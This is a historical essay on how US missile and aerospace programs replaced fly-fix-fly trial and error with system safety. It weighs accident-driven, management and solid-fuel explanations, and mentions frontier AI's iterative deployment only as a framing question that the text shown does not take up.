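# How US missile and aerospace programs moved away from fly-fix-fly, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

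## Trial and error in military aviation before the missiles

Fly-fix-fly is the practice of building a vehicle, flying it until something goes wrong, repairing the fault and flying again. American military aviation worked largely this way until the late 1950s. The US Air Force then began to add system safety, in which engineers look for dangers across a whole system while it is still being designed and try to remove them before the first loss. The Air Force first required this on its nuclear missile programs in the early 1960s. The other armed services and NASA adopted it over the following years.

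Accounts differ on why the Air Force moved away from trial and error, and how completely it did so. In one, the cause was a run of missile accidents. In another, it was mostly better management and new missile designs. In a third, trial and error never went away and only became more formal. The dispute also bears on whether the conditions that pushed the Air Force away from trial and error hold for companies building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These companies release their systems in stages and correct them from experience, a practice known as iterative deployment.

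### How the loop worked

According to *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, engineers designed an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, dealing with obvious dangers as they went, and pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes what happened after a crash. Investigators reconstructed the cause, and engineers changed the design or the procedure so that the same cause would not bring down another aircraft. In time, the authorities wrote these changes into standards, codes of practice and regulations, which gave the designers of later aircraft more rules to start from.

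*Design of Aircraft for Safety* (Pennoni, 1965) shows the last of these steps in practice. It describes faults found in the hydraulic systems, electrical circuits, wings and landing gear of Air Force aircraft in service, along with their corrections, and draws design principles from them.

Leveson credits the loop with reducing repeat accidents from the same causes. It works best when each design resembles the last, which is why airliners, whose designs change slowly, remain its great success. According to the textbook chapter, it also "worked best with low, slow aircraft". This is probably because a slow crash more often left a pilot to question and wreckage to examine, and the aircraft cost less to replace.

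Finding faults by flying has limits. Some faults show up as a rough engine or a stiff control, and mechanics fix them cheaply, but others give no sign until the aircraft crashes. If a design has *k* faults that show up only in a crash, finding them all by flying means losing at least *k* aircraft. A fault that brings down one flight in 10,000 stays hidden, on average, for 10,000 flights. A large air force flies that many quickly, but a small test program may never reach that number. What investigators learn from a crash also applies only to the design that crashed, and a new engine or control system brings faults that no earlier wreck could have revealed.

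Even a successful fix is expensive when it comes late. For a later generation of fighters, the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) lists at least $110 million for 66 safety changes to the F-14 between 1973 and 1982, and about $40 million for 35 changes to the F-15, counting only the engineering proposals. The agency estimates that such changes add at least 15 to 20 percent to the reported cost of accidents. Leveson cites an estimate that designers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions in the earliest phases of a project, long before the first flight.

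"Fly-fix-fly" seems to be a label that safety engineers applied in retrospect, usually to name the practice they had replaced. The surviving quotations from critics of the practice in the 1940s and 1950s do not contain the phrase. As late as July 1973, John H. Reed, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, made the same contrast in other words. His *Keynote Address Delivered to the 1st International System Safety Symposium* (reprinted 2023) criticized an "after-the-fact approach" to highway safety and called for a "first time safe" one. The phrase does appear in the Air Force handbook of 2000 and in Leveson's 2003 paper. *History of System Safety* (2018), in nearly the same words as the textbook chapter, says that trial and error in aviation "became known as" fly-fix-fly, but gives no date. An earlier use in the trade press or an Air Force manual is quite possible, but this evidence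 gives no good reason to attribute the phrase to engineers in 1950.

### Hazards, failures and reliability

The case against relying on the fly-fix-fly loop depends on the distinction between failures and hazards. A part fails when it stops meeting its specification. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, whether or not any part has failed. Reliability is the probability that an item meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. The Air Force Safety Agency defines safety as freedom from the conditions that cause death, injury or damage. Since nobody can remove all such conditions, the agency treats safety as relative, a level of risk that someone with authority has examined and accepted.

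Take an aircraft whose wheels fold whenever the pilot pulls a certain lever. After landing, the pilot reaches for the flaps and pulls the wrong lever. The lever, the valve and the hydraulic pump all do exactly what their specifications require, and the aircraft drops onto its belly with fuel still in its tanks. No part failed, and a more reliable pump would only have folded the wheels more surely. The hazard lay in a design that let the wheels fold with the aircraft's weight on them. (A dead reading lamp in the cabin is the opposite case, a failure that endangers nobody.)

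Engineers can add a switch that blocks the landing gear lever while the aircraft is on the ground. But the switch can stick, leaving the pilot unable to raise the wheels in flight. Adding the switch makes the aircraft safer but slightly less reliable. This illustrates Leveson's point that preventing failures and preventing hazards take different kinds of engineering, which sometimes conflict. An organization that measures only how often parts break will not know whether it is preventing hazards.

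### The losses, and why pilots took the blame

From 1952 to 1966 the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, about ten a week. The losses killed 8,547 people, including 3,822 pilots. Leveson takes these figures from a 1972 book by the safety engineer Willie Hammer. The first system safety requirements were in force for part of this period, but the Air Force did not extend them from missiles to aircraft until 1963, so practically all the lost aircraft had been developed by fly-fix-fly.

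In the mid-1950s the Air Force had more than 10 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours, at a cost of around $100 million a year, according to the Air Force Safety Agency. The Air Force later defined a major, or "Class A", accident as one that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or does damage above a set dollar threshold. At 10 per 100,000 hours, an aircraft that flew 3,000 hours in its life had about a one in four chance of a major accident. Even so, the rate had fallen well below its 1947 level. *A Plague of Accidents*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts that year's rate at 44.22, and Aviation Week (1959) reported the 1958 rate of 10.4 as a record low.

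Investigators blamed most of these accidents on the pilot, probably in part because they worked backward from the wreck. The pilot makes the last decision before most crashes, so investigators came to that decision first. In the case of the folding wheels, "the pilot pulled the wrong lever" was true and was enough to close the file. The remedy was then a warning or more training, and the next pilot had the same two levers. A verdict of pilot error could therefore stop the fly-fix-fly loop from working at all, because the lesson never reached the designers.

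A later case shows how easily an equipment fault could have been mistaken for pilot error. A safety engineer working on the Pave Low, an Air Force helicopter, found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. If an aircraft had hit a hillside before he found the fault, the inquiry might well have concluded that the pilot flew too low. The engineer knew that two jets, the RF-4C and the A-7D, used the same system, and he checked with the people responsible for them. The Air Force quickly barred all three aircraft from certain low-level missions until it had corrected the equipment.

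No one knows how many of the accidents blamed on pilots involved a design fault. The Air Force Safety Agency attributes about two-thirds of mishaps to operations and one-third to logistics, which includes material failures, but it acknowledges that both groups include design problems that are hard to count.

### The engineers who objected

Some engineers in the aircraft industry thought the explanation was too simple. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, Amos L. Wood was the first to make the case formally, in a talk on how an aircraft manufacturer should organize a safety program. He gave it in New York in January 1946, at the annual meeting of the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences. Wood wanted a "continuous focus of safety in design" and analysis before accidents as well as after them. He also wanted designs that would keep personnel errors to a minimum, which made pilots' mistakes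 something for designers to address.

William Stieglitz went further in September of the same year, in a paper called "Engineering for Safety" that the institute printed in February 1948. He wrote that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes," just as performance and structural strength are. He argued that safety was a specialty like aerodynamics and that no ordinary engineer could keep up with all of it, so a manufacturer needed a safety group with the same standing as its stress and weight groups.

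Stieglitz also saw why such a group would have trouble defending its budget. When an accident does not happen, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it. Fly-fix-fly avoids this problem because a crash demonstrates the fault, and the absence of further crashes of that kind is at least some evidence that the repair worked. The same difficulty complicates every later attempt to measure what system safety achieved.

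The third of these early figures is C.O. Miller, who spoke in 1954 at a seminar of the Flight Safety Foundation, which brought together engineers, operators and managers under Jerome Lederer, later NASA's head of safety. Miller's talk was titled "Applying Lessons Learned from Accident Investigations to Design Through a Systems Safety Concept", and Leveson thinks this may be the first use of the term "system safety". As the title suggests, Miller started from accident investigations, as any practitioner of fly-fix-fly would, and wanted their lessons to reach the designers of the next aircraft. Wood had likewise asked for analysis after accidents as well as in advance, so both men still wanted to learn from experience.

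There is less evidence for this early movement than the number of modern accounts suggests. Wood's paper was still unpublished when *The Maturing of Safety Into an Engineering Discipline* (Wickham and Moore, 1968) listed it as a reference. The Air Force handbook takes its quotations of Wood and Stieglitz from a 1966 paper by Miller, who had good reason at the time to show that his young discipline had a long history. Leveson writes that "many" flight engineers in industry rejected the blame on pilots, but her statement of their argument follows Stieglitz's sentence almost word for word. The three papers show that the idea of designing safety in existed by 1946, but not that many people held it.

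The Air Force moved partly away from fly-fix-fly. It set up a Directorate of Flight Safety Research in 1950, and from 1954 the directorate brought together specialists from the service and industry to discuss the safety of propulsion, electrical systems, flight controls and other parts of the aircraft. Leveson judges that these meetings made the work more professional, but that participants still considered each subsystem separately.

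### Missiles in a hurry

In the same year the Air Force committed itself to the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can deliver a nuclear warhead more than 5,500 kilometres away. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, and the warhead then coasts in an arc through space. Atlas and Titan were the first American ICBMs. Thor, an intermediate-range missile (IRBM), could reach the Soviet Union only from nearer bases, and the Air Force stationed it in Britain.

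The Air Force hurried because work on the hydrogen bomb had shown by 1954 that a very powerful warhead could be light enough for a rocket of practical size, and because American officials feared that the Soviet Union would build such a missile first. The Air Force made Atlas its highest priority that year. In 1955 it added Titan, in case Atlas failed, and Thor, which it could field sooner. Leveson writes of "intense political pressure" to produce a nuclear weapon that could be delivered as a deterrent.

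To save time, the Air Force adopted concurrency, which means developing, producing, testing and deploying a weapon all at once instead of in sequence. Normally, engineers finish most flight tests before full production starts, so they can fix a failed design by revising the drawings. Under concurrency, when a test fails, the factory is already building missiles, contractors are pouring concrete for the launch sites, and crews are learning procedures for a vehicle that is still changing. Fixing the problem then means changing hardware, buildings and manuals that already exist. The program's managers judged that the years they gained were worth the rework.

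Concurrency therefore kept the fly-fix-fly approach but made each cycle more expensive. Missiles also had no pilot to bring a faulty machine home and describe what had gone wrong, as aircraft pilots sometimes could. The first programs had no safety group like the one Stieglitz had asked for eight years earlier. According to Leveson, no one on Atlas and Titan was specifically responsible for system safety. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for safety in his own work, as was usual at the time.

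## The view that accidents forced the change

The best-known explanation is that Air Force missiles kept blowing up, and the service could not keep relying on explosions to learn what to fix. Some of the engineers who developed system safety in the 1960s gave this explanation, and their successors still do. The fullest version comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked in safety engineering for 40 years.

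### The argument

The early missiles were dangerous to handle even when nobody was trying to launch them. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, describes liquids as cold as −320°F, gases at 6,000 pounds per square inch, and propellants that were sometimes deadlier than the poison gases of World War II. (The poisonous propellants were those of Titan II. Atlas burned kerosene with liquid oxygen.)

According to Leveson, the missiles "blew up frequently and with devastating results". They had no pilots, so investigators could not blame pilot error as they had with aircraft. The investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management. Many of the problems were interface hazards, meaning dangers that arise where parts, people or procedures meet. An engineer responsible for only one part was unlikely to notice them.

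Her main example is the Atlas F, a version of Atlas that stood upright in an underground silo. Four of the 71 missiles, nearly 6 percent, exploded in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Investigators found so much to correct that the Air Force retired the whole fleet after less than two years, though it was meant to last at least ten, and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. Fly-fix-fly could still prevent an accident from happening twice, but the Defense Department concluded that the approach was "too costly and, in the case of nuclear weapons, unacceptable".

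Leveson adds a later case to show how a record of past accidents can mislead. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of more than $1.2 billion. The program office had cut back its system safety work, and its risk analysis covered only problems that had appeared on earlier launches. Analysts rated the process for generating flight software constants a low risk because it had never caused trouble, but it became one of the critical factors in the loss. The case supports her reasoning about new technology, but it cannot show why the Air Force changed its approach around 1960.

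Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Missile accidents were frequent and expensive. Flight and accident records can confirm or refute this.
2. Investigators, with no pilot to blame, traced many of the accidents to design, operations and management. The accident reports show what they found, though not always why they looked there.
3. Engineers could have found many of these dangers beforehand by analyzing the whole system. This is harder to check, but the reports at least show whether the dangers were visible in the design.
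4. Correcting faults after each loss cost too much, as the retirement of the Atlas F showed. Budgets, and the reasons officials gave at the time, can test this.
5. An accident with a nuclear weapon would be unacceptable even once. This is a value judgment that few people would dispute.
6. The Defense Department recognized all this and required system safety for that reason. This is a factual claim about motives. Dates can test it, since an accident cannot have caused a requirement that came before it.

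The conclusion is that accidents forced the Air Force to give up fly-fix-fly.

The absence of pilots explains less than it seems to, because missiles still had launch crews and technicians to blame. Leveson quotes a 1984 handbook from the Air Force's Space Division that attributes launch failures to gyroscopes and electrical plugs installed the wrong way round, and to skipped steps in procedures. Investigators could have ended an inquiry by blaming a technician who reversed a plug as easily as by blaming a pilot who pulled the wrong lever. If they went on to ask why the plug fitted both ways, the absence of a pilot does not fully explain why they did.

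The argument about nuclear weapons, however, does not depend on the missile accidents. If one nuclear accident is too many, that was already true before the first Atlas flew. *The History of System Safety* makes the case on these grounds alone, saying that nuclear weapons and space travel had to be "first-time safe". The frequent missile explosions were expensive, but engineers could learn from them. They could learn from a nuclear detonation only after it was too late. Evidence that missile accidents were rarer or less expensive than Leveson believes would therefore weaken the argument from cost but not the argument from nuclear weapons.

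### How the story spread

Leveson wrote decades after the events and relied on earlier authors. She cites Rodgers's 1971 textbook, *Introduction to system safety engineering*, for the cost of repairing the Atlas F and the decision to retire it. Her description of the propellants and her figures for aircraft losses come from Willie Hammer. Her account of the silo accidents comes from the Space Division handbook, a guide for managers who bought weapons and spacecraft. The Space Division had inherited the work of the Air Force's original missile organization, so its staff may have had good records, but they were writing about 20 years after the accidents.

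Leveson cites no memo, directive or report for the decisive step, the Defense Department's judgment that fly-fix-fly was too costly and unacceptable. The footnote at that point in her 2003 paper is about the 1999 Titan IV launch.

Leveson had already told the story in her 1995 book *Safeware*. Parts of it went into the 2003 paper, and much of the same text reappears almost word for word in *Safety III*. But the list of causes of launch failures changed. In 2003 it began with the reversed gyroscopes and plugs, which sound like assembly mistakes. In 2020, citing the handbook's 1987 edition, Leveson replaced these with inadequate requirements, single-point failures and construction errors. Both lists include skipped procedures and managers' decisions to press on under schedule pressure. Either the Air Force revised its handbook or Leveson summarized it differently, but the newer list fits the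 conclusion about design better.

Leveson made the strongest version of this claim in *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for NASA's magazine *ASK*. She wrote that investigations of the early losses showed the importance of treating safety as a system problem, and that "as a result, systems engineering and system safety" came into being. This cannot be right about systems engineering, because the Air Force hired a contractor to do it for the ICBM program in 1954, three years before the first Atlas flight. *System Safety Approach to Acquisition Risk and Cost Management*, a web page on buying weapons from the Navy's safety center, similarly attributed system safety to the need to avert failures in the American space and rocket program of the late 1950s and early 1960s.

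The Air Force Safety Agency's 2000 handbook instead describes system safety as "a grass roots movement" that began among engineers in the 1940s, out of general dissatisfaction with fly-fix-fly. The handbook lists the Space Division handbook as a source, but its account of how the discipline developed doesn't mention missile explosions. That account relies mainly on C.O. Miller's 1966 paper and a 1965 paper by G.F. Ruff and G.P. Haviland about early Air Force efforts.

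The same handbook contains the often-quoted line "'Fly-fix-fly' has been replaced with identify-analyze-control". The line ends a discussion of what system safety costs and saves, in a chapter mostly about aircraft. Just before it, the agency points out that the roughly 50 aircraft the Air Force lost in 1989 amounted to a whole fighter wing. The line is good evidence of Air Force doctrine in 2000, but it gives little evidence of the Air Force's reasons around 1960.

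Later writers have combined these texts. The abstract of *History of System Safety* (2018) shares its "first-time safe" sentence with the textbook chapter, whose first edition appeared in 2004. Another sentence in the abstract, about building safer equipment by "applying lessons learned from accident investigations", follows the Air Force handbook almost exactly. Leveson and the Air Force Safety Agency both misspell Rodgers's name as "Rogers", which may mean that one took the reference from the other, though the name is easy to misspell.

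Someone who reads the missile story in half a dozen places may therefore be reading Rodgers, Hammer and the Space Division handbook each time.

### Evidence from the time

At least one engineer gave the same explanation while the change was still under way, so it did not originate in later textbooks. Rex Gordon (1964), in *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems*, wrote that the need for contracts to include safety work had "become apparent from costly missile mishap experience". But Gordon was already part of the new profession, and he was not speaking for the officials who wrote the requirements.

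Gallant presented *Safety engineering for the man*, which discussed potential safety problems in Atlas, at an Air Force and industry conference on the safety of missile and space systems. The surviving catalog entry gives no date, so the paper could have been a response to accidents or an attempt to anticipate them.

*Appendix 6.1 Fletcher Committee Report Redacted* (2016) contains the papers of a government study group on Minuteman's "flexibility and safety" from August and September 1961. They include a letter about required changes to the missile's electronic ground equipment, sent to Brigadier General S.C. Phillips, who ran the Minuteman program and later directed Apollo. Officials were therefore studying Minuteman's safety about a year before either Minuteman or the Atlas F entered service, so the Atlas F explosions cannot have prompted the study. Accidents with earlier missiles might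 have, or fear of a launch that nobody had ordered.

### What the profession had to gain

The story was useful to the people who told it. Before the military wrote safety into its contracts, companies paid for much of their safety work out of overhead, the general costs they spread across all their business. Donald Layton (1970), a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, recalled in *Hazarding an Opinion* that military specifications led people outside the field to see that safety work "might be funded by other than overhead". George Peters (1996), a former president of the System Safety Society, wrote in *A Personal Perspective on System Safety* that the Air Force's specifications "provided money for specialized groups" to do a separate job called system safety engineering.

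The society itself grew up around the requirement. By Gordon's account of its founding, published in 2014, about 40 people met at the University of Southern California on December 4, 1963. The university was running a course, under an Air Force contract, for people who would manage the newly required safety programs. Ten of those present signed the roll and paid the $2 fee, Gordon among them. By 1973 the society had more than 700 members. (Layton, writing that year, put the founding in 1962, which shows how quickly even insiders lost track of dates.)

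A profession in this position needs to explain why customers should keep paying. As William Stieglitz had warned in 1946, it cannot point to the accidents it prevented. A founding story about exploding missiles lets it cite actual accidents instead.

Leveson has a different stake, because she wrote *Safety III* to rebut Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who describes conventional safety practice as largely reactive. Her case is stronger if American defense engineers stopped relying on fly-fix-fly 60 or 70 years ago.

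The story may still be true. An author with a stake in it could not easily invent a silo explosion, which leaves a crater and an official report. The explanation of why officials acted as they did is more open to error, and it is also the least documented part of the story. The claim that accidents forced the change therefore deserves less confidence until documents or dates support it, and the number of times people have repeated it is weak evidence.

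The profession's interests can also explain why it has two origin stories. Dating the discipline to 1946 makes it seem respectable, and tracing it to a series of disasters makes it seem urgent. In 1964 Gordon pointed to missile accidents, but in 2014, as the society's historian, he traced the concept to the papers that Amos Wood and Stieglitz gave in 1946. He added that most engineering practice had hardly changed by then. The two stories are compatible if engineers had the idea in the 1940s but lacked the money and authority to apply it until the missile accidents.

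### Other histories

*Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed English and Dutch publications from 1979 to 1988 and found that a system approach entered mainstream safety science only in that decade, starting with plants that process chemicals, oil and gas. The Air Force had adopted its version some 20 years earlier. Leveson argues that the approach is so little known because Cold War secrecy confined it to a small group of engineers and companies. Swuste and colleagues also credit the major disasters of the 1980s with producing much of the new knowledge about process safety. That makes it more plausible that accidents can change an industry's methods, but it is not evidence about the Air Force.

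*System Safety in Early Manned Space Program* (Hansen and Pitts, 2005) challenges this view more directly. Frederick Hansen was a retired naval aviator, and Donald Pitts served on the staff of the Air Force's chief of safety. They argue that the first four decades of powered flight had already shown fly-fix-fly to be ineffective and expensive. In 1920 alone, accidents killed 51 members of the Army Air Service and damaged or destroyed 312 airplanes.

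Hansen and Pitts think the military was practicing system safety by 1954, on the X-15, a rocket plane built to fly at the edge of space. Engineers used the first feasibility studies to identify its major hazards, and its engine specification required that no single malfunction endanger the pilot. If this counts as system safety, the Air Force was using it three years before the first Atlas flew.

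The X-15 example counts only in part. A rule about single malfunctions does nothing about hazards that arise when every part works as specified. Hansen and Pitts also apply later terms to the period, calling Los Angeles "the aerospace Mecca of system safety engineers" when Miller had perhaps only just coined the term. And the X-15's engineers still learned from breakages. One aircraft broke in half on landing, and an engine exploded during a ground test with the pilot Scott Crossfield in the cockpit. He survived, partly because the engineers were testing the engine on the ground before flying it.

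The X-15 is a problem for Leveson's account, because its engineers looked for dangers in advance on the grounds that a pilot would be on board. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the first quantitative system safety analysis, in 1958, was also for a piloted craft, the Dyna-Soar space glider. Hansen and Pitts note that engineers in a hurry could accept higher risks on unmanned test flights and rely on fly-fix-fly. Having no pilot may have made accidents harder to explain away, as Leveson believes, but it also made trial and error easier to tolerate. A missile that failed over the ocean wasted money and time, but one that exploded in its silo could kill the crew working on it.

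## The view that management and new designs did most of the work

Historians of the missile programs barely mention safety engineers. They say the Air Force lost fewer missiles because it gained control over its contractors, its schedules and, above all, changes to its designs, and because it replaced liquid-fuel missiles with solid-fuel ones. In this view, system safety was one small part of a wider move to systems engineering, the discipline of designing every part of a complex product, including its ground equipment and operating procedures, to work together.

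Stephen Johnson gives the fullest version of this view in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002). Thomas Hughes likewise argues in *Rescuing Prometheus* (2000) that Atlas was too complicated to complete without systems engineering.

The managers who ran the program said much the same at the time, though they, like safety engineers, had reputations and contracts to protect. In 1964 Air & Space Forces Magazine called the missile force "first and foremost a triumph of engineering" and attributed its success to good order. The article also wrongly credited the program with PERT, a scheduling method that the Navy had developed for its Polaris missile.

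### A contractor to check the other contractors

The Air Force usually hired one prime contractor to design and assemble a weapon. For Atlas this would have been Convair, an aircraft company that had worked on the missile since 1946. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the ballistic missile program, doubted that any aircraft company had the scientific talent for the job. In 1954 he hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the technical work, while Convair and other companies built the parts.

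The aircraft industry pressed hard to reverse the decision, according to Jacob Neufeld (1990), who wrote the Air Force's official history of the program. Schriever replied in February 1955 with a ten-page memo accusing the companies of trying to escape Air Force control and eliminate a competitor. The Air Force did bar Ramo-Wooldridge from making missile hardware without special permission, which gave the firm less reason to favor parts it could sell.

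An October 1956 agreement made Ramo-Wooldridge responsible for solving problems where subsystems met, overseeing the detailed designs and keeping the contractors on schedule. Its engineers had already helped redesign the Atlas nose cone, which cut the missile's planned weight from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds and the number of engines from five to three. They also found a trajectory for Titan that added 600 miles to its range.

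These gains were in performance, not safety. Johnson also notes that Schriever and the firm both needed proof that the firm was worth its fee, which is probably one reason its successes are so well documented. Colonel Edward Hall, the program's senior rocket engineer, was unimpressed. He had taken his post on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge would have no authority over him or his contractors, and he thought missiles needed experiments more than scientific analysis.

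The firm's engineers saw early that they could not rely on flight tests alone. They calculated that a missile would have to succeed in 90 percent of tests under ideal conditions to work half the time in war. To meet that target, each subsystem could fail only 2 to 3 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a subsystem fails no more than 3 percent of the time, engineers need about 99 flights without a failure of that subsystem, and every flight used up a missile.

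So the engineers did as much testing as they could on the ground. They fired engines with the missile tied down and stressed components until they broke. The Air Force had contractors report failures. Engineers at Space Technology Laboratories, as Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division became known, sorted the reports in a central database to find the weakest parts.

### No change without a record

The early missiles still failed often. Engineers traced a number of the test failures to differences between the missile on the launch pad and its drawings. Contractors, launch crews and the Air Force had modified missiles in a hurry without recording the changes.

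Ramo-Wooldridge had contributed to the problem. Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that the company's engineers could issue binding directives but often preferred to persuade contractors in meetings. As a result, many design changes left no contractual record.

Johnson gives the example of an engineer who raises the voltage of a missile's power supply from 5 volts to 7. Every component that uses the supply then has to change as well. Suppose that technicians at the launch site make this change to cure a weak signal, and nobody records it:

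1. The drawings still show 5 volts, so the guidance contractor builds the next guidance unit for 5 volts and tests it at 5 volts. It passes.
2. At the launch site the unit receives 7 volts. It overheats during the flight, and the missile goes off course.
3. Investigators test an identical unit at 5 volts, as the drawings specify, and find nothing wrong. The power supply that could have shown them the cause is at the bottom of the ocean.
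4. They "correct" some other part, and the next missile fails in the same way.

Configuration control prevents this by requiring a board with members from every affected group to approve the voltage change in writing before anyone makes it. The guidance engineer on the board points out that the guidance unit cannot take 7 volts, so the board either rejects the change or approves it together with a new unit. If it approves the change, the staff update the drawings, specifications and test procedures. Before launch, inspectors compare the missile with those records.

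Real changes could spread much further. In an example from the 1964 magazine article, a turbopump that vibrates more than its specification allows could force changes to the engines, the structure and even the nuclear warhead.

Boeing had developed the method on its aircraft and brought it to Minuteman, where the Air Force adopted it in the autumn of 1959. The Atlas program set up its own board, starting with a missile that flew in September 1960. Minuteman's manager, Phillips, also used the method to control spending. Engineers had to estimate the cost and delay of any change they wanted, or the board would turn it down.

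Configuration control catches departures from the drawings, but not mistakes in the drawings themselves. To catch those, the Air Force relied on design reviews, in which engineers and officers examined a design at set points before work continued. Air Force Systems Command's *AFSCM 375-5* (1966), a manual on managing systems engineering, made these reviews standard for future programs. They included a critical design review and an inspection of the first article built.

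### How much management explains

Some evidence from the time supports this account. In November 1960 an Air Force board blamed the missiles' poor reliability on inadequate testing, training, configuration control and quality control. Of 13 failures in the Atlas D flight tests, Johnson attributes four to personnel errors, five to random part failures, and two to design flaws that the tests uncovered. Better inspection and training could plausibly have prevented many of these failures.

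The European rocket Europa is a rough comparison. Several governments built it in the 1960s through a joint organization, ELDO, which could neither award contracts nor direct the technical work. The first time the German and Italian teams joined their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters. Every flight that involved more than one stage failed, and Johnson blames all but one of these failures on problems at the interfaces between parts. ELDO's successor, the European Space Agency, borrowed American management methods and did much better. But poor control over changes was only one of ELDO's handicaps, because it also had to deal with seven governments that guarded their technology from one another.

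However, part of the American improvement came from undoing damage caused by the program's own haste. Neufeld reports that in 1955 Schriever's allies won approval for procedures that cut the number of reviewing authorities from 42 to ten. This sped up decisions, but Johnson argues that Schriever's organization also discarded checks that had kept technical, financial and operational staff informed. By 1962 Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis had concluded that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS".

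The timing also limits how much systems engineering can explain. Ramo-Wooldridge was directing the technical work from 1954, so the early missiles failed under its supervision. Configuration control came later and is a more plausible cause of the improvement, but it did not prevent Atlas F missiles from exploding in their silos. The Atlas program set up its change board about two years before the fleet entered service in late 1962, and the explosions came after that.

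This is not surprising, because a missile can match its drawings exactly and still be dangerous. An Atlas crew prepared the missile for launch by pumping about 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen (LOX) into it in less than five minutes, and Neufeld explains that a chance spark could set off an explosion. If the approved design and procedure contain a hazard like this, configuration control ensures that every missile has it.

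Air Force Systems Command's manual lists safety among specialties that include reliability, maintainability and transportation. This fits the view that system safety was a small part of something larger, but it also shows that the Air Force considered safety a separate job that the other specialists would not necessarily do. Invention & Technology's *The Secret Triumph Of American Engineering*, an article on Hughes's book, concedes that the systems approach "cannot be precisely defined", which makes it easy to credit the approach with almost any improvement.

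Failures matter in this account too. Johnson calls his section on configuration control "Responding to Failure", and he describes how failed tests and cost overruns brought pressure from Congress. After a Titan I exploded at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in December 1960, the Secretary of Defense ordered an investigation, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings the following spring. Johnson differs from Leveson on what the failures led to. In his account, the Air Force responded mainly by tightening management to make missiles more reliable and their costs more predictable.

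### From liquid to solid fuel

The other half of the explanation is that the Air Force switched to solid-propellant missiles. The factory casts the fuel and oxidizer as a block inside the rocket, so the missile needs no liquid oxygen tanks, turbopumps or fuelling before launch. It can stay in its silo for years, and the crew can launch it within seconds.

In late 1957 Hall persuaded Schriever that large solid-fuel rockets would work, and in 1958 the Air Force began developing Minuteman. With the new missile, the Air Force removed the danger of loading propellant instead of asking crews to manage it more carefully. A system safety engineer would have recommended this change, but the Air Force made it mainly for speed and cost.

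Johnson writes that two explosions during propellant loading in 1960, of an Atlas in March and a Titan I in December, helped spur Minuteman's development. At most they can have added urgency, because the program was about two years old when the Atlas exploded, and the first Minuteman flew in February 1961.

Solid fuel also brought a new danger, because a missile that is always ready to fly might launch without an order. To study how this could happen, engineers later used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes.

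Minuteman met its budget and schedule, but it had both a simpler design and better management, so we cannot tell from its record which mattered more. The older Atlas, Titan and Thor rockets help separate the two because they kept their liquid propellants when they became satellite launchers. From the mid-1960s they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, so a reliable rocket did not require solid fuel. Better management was not the only reason they became reliable. David Spires (2021), in *Assured Access*, also points to gradual improvements in their engines, airframes and guidance.

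This record is less informative about safety in a silo. Crews load a satellite launcher's propellants from a distance, in the open, for a launch, whereas Atlas F crews repeatedly rehearsed the loading underground without launching.

### Why the Air Force retired the Atlas F

Leveson, following Rodgers, writes that the Air Force retired the Atlas F because of the cost of safety modifications after the silo explosions. The official histories give a different reason. John Greenwood (1979), in *Space and Missile Systems Organization*, writes that the Air Force retired Atlas and Titan I in 1964 and 1965 because they were older, less efficient and less economical than Minuteman.

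The Air Force was planning to replace Atlas long before any Atlas F exploded. *ICBM Force Objectives*, an Air Force planning memo from February 1958, called Atlas and Titan "expensive and complex" and expected Minuteman to start replacing them in 1963. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7* (1961 or 1962), General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to delay a decision to retire Atlas by another year, arguing that most of the money was already spent.

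But Atlas was retired sooner than these plans called for. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* includes a table with 117 Atlas missiles still in service in 1967. A later comment on McNamara's plans, published among the State Department's Kennedy-era papers, mentions faster retirement of the Atlas E and Titan I but not the Atlas F. By November 1964 McNamara was recommending that every Atlas and Titan I be retired by June 1965. This brought the Atlas F's retirement forward by at least two years, and the explosions may well have contributed to the change.

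The best evidence of why the old missiles were retired is *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, written in late 1964. General Earle Wheeler agreed to the retirement provided that McNamara kept a planned force of 1,200 Minuteman missiles instead of cutting it to 1,000. He noted that Minuteman could withstand a closer nuclear explosion and took less time to launch. He also doubted that the Atlas F could prove its reliability in a reasonable time before it was due to retire. Retiring the old missiles would save $515 million, which could pay for many of the extra Minutemen.

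Wheeler did not mention silo explosions or the cost of safety modifications. His doubts about the Atlas F may partly reflect the explosions, and the $515 million may include repairs that the Air Force would no longer need to make, but he did not break the figure down. The Senate also held hearings on the missiles in the summer of 1964, and testimony about the cost of the modifications would test Rodgers's claim more directly.

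The choice of which missiles to keep supports the same conclusion as Wheeler's reasons. The Air Force retired the Atlas D, the Atlas E and the Titan I along with the Atlas F, and explosions in Atlas F silos cannot explain the other retirements. If danger to crews had decided the matter, the Titan II would also have been an obvious candidate for retirement, since it too stood in silos and used poisonous liquid propellants. But the Air Force kept the Titan II, which could store those propellants on board and launch quickly. Lemnitzer had praised it as the only quick-reacting missile that could carry a 6,000-pound payload.

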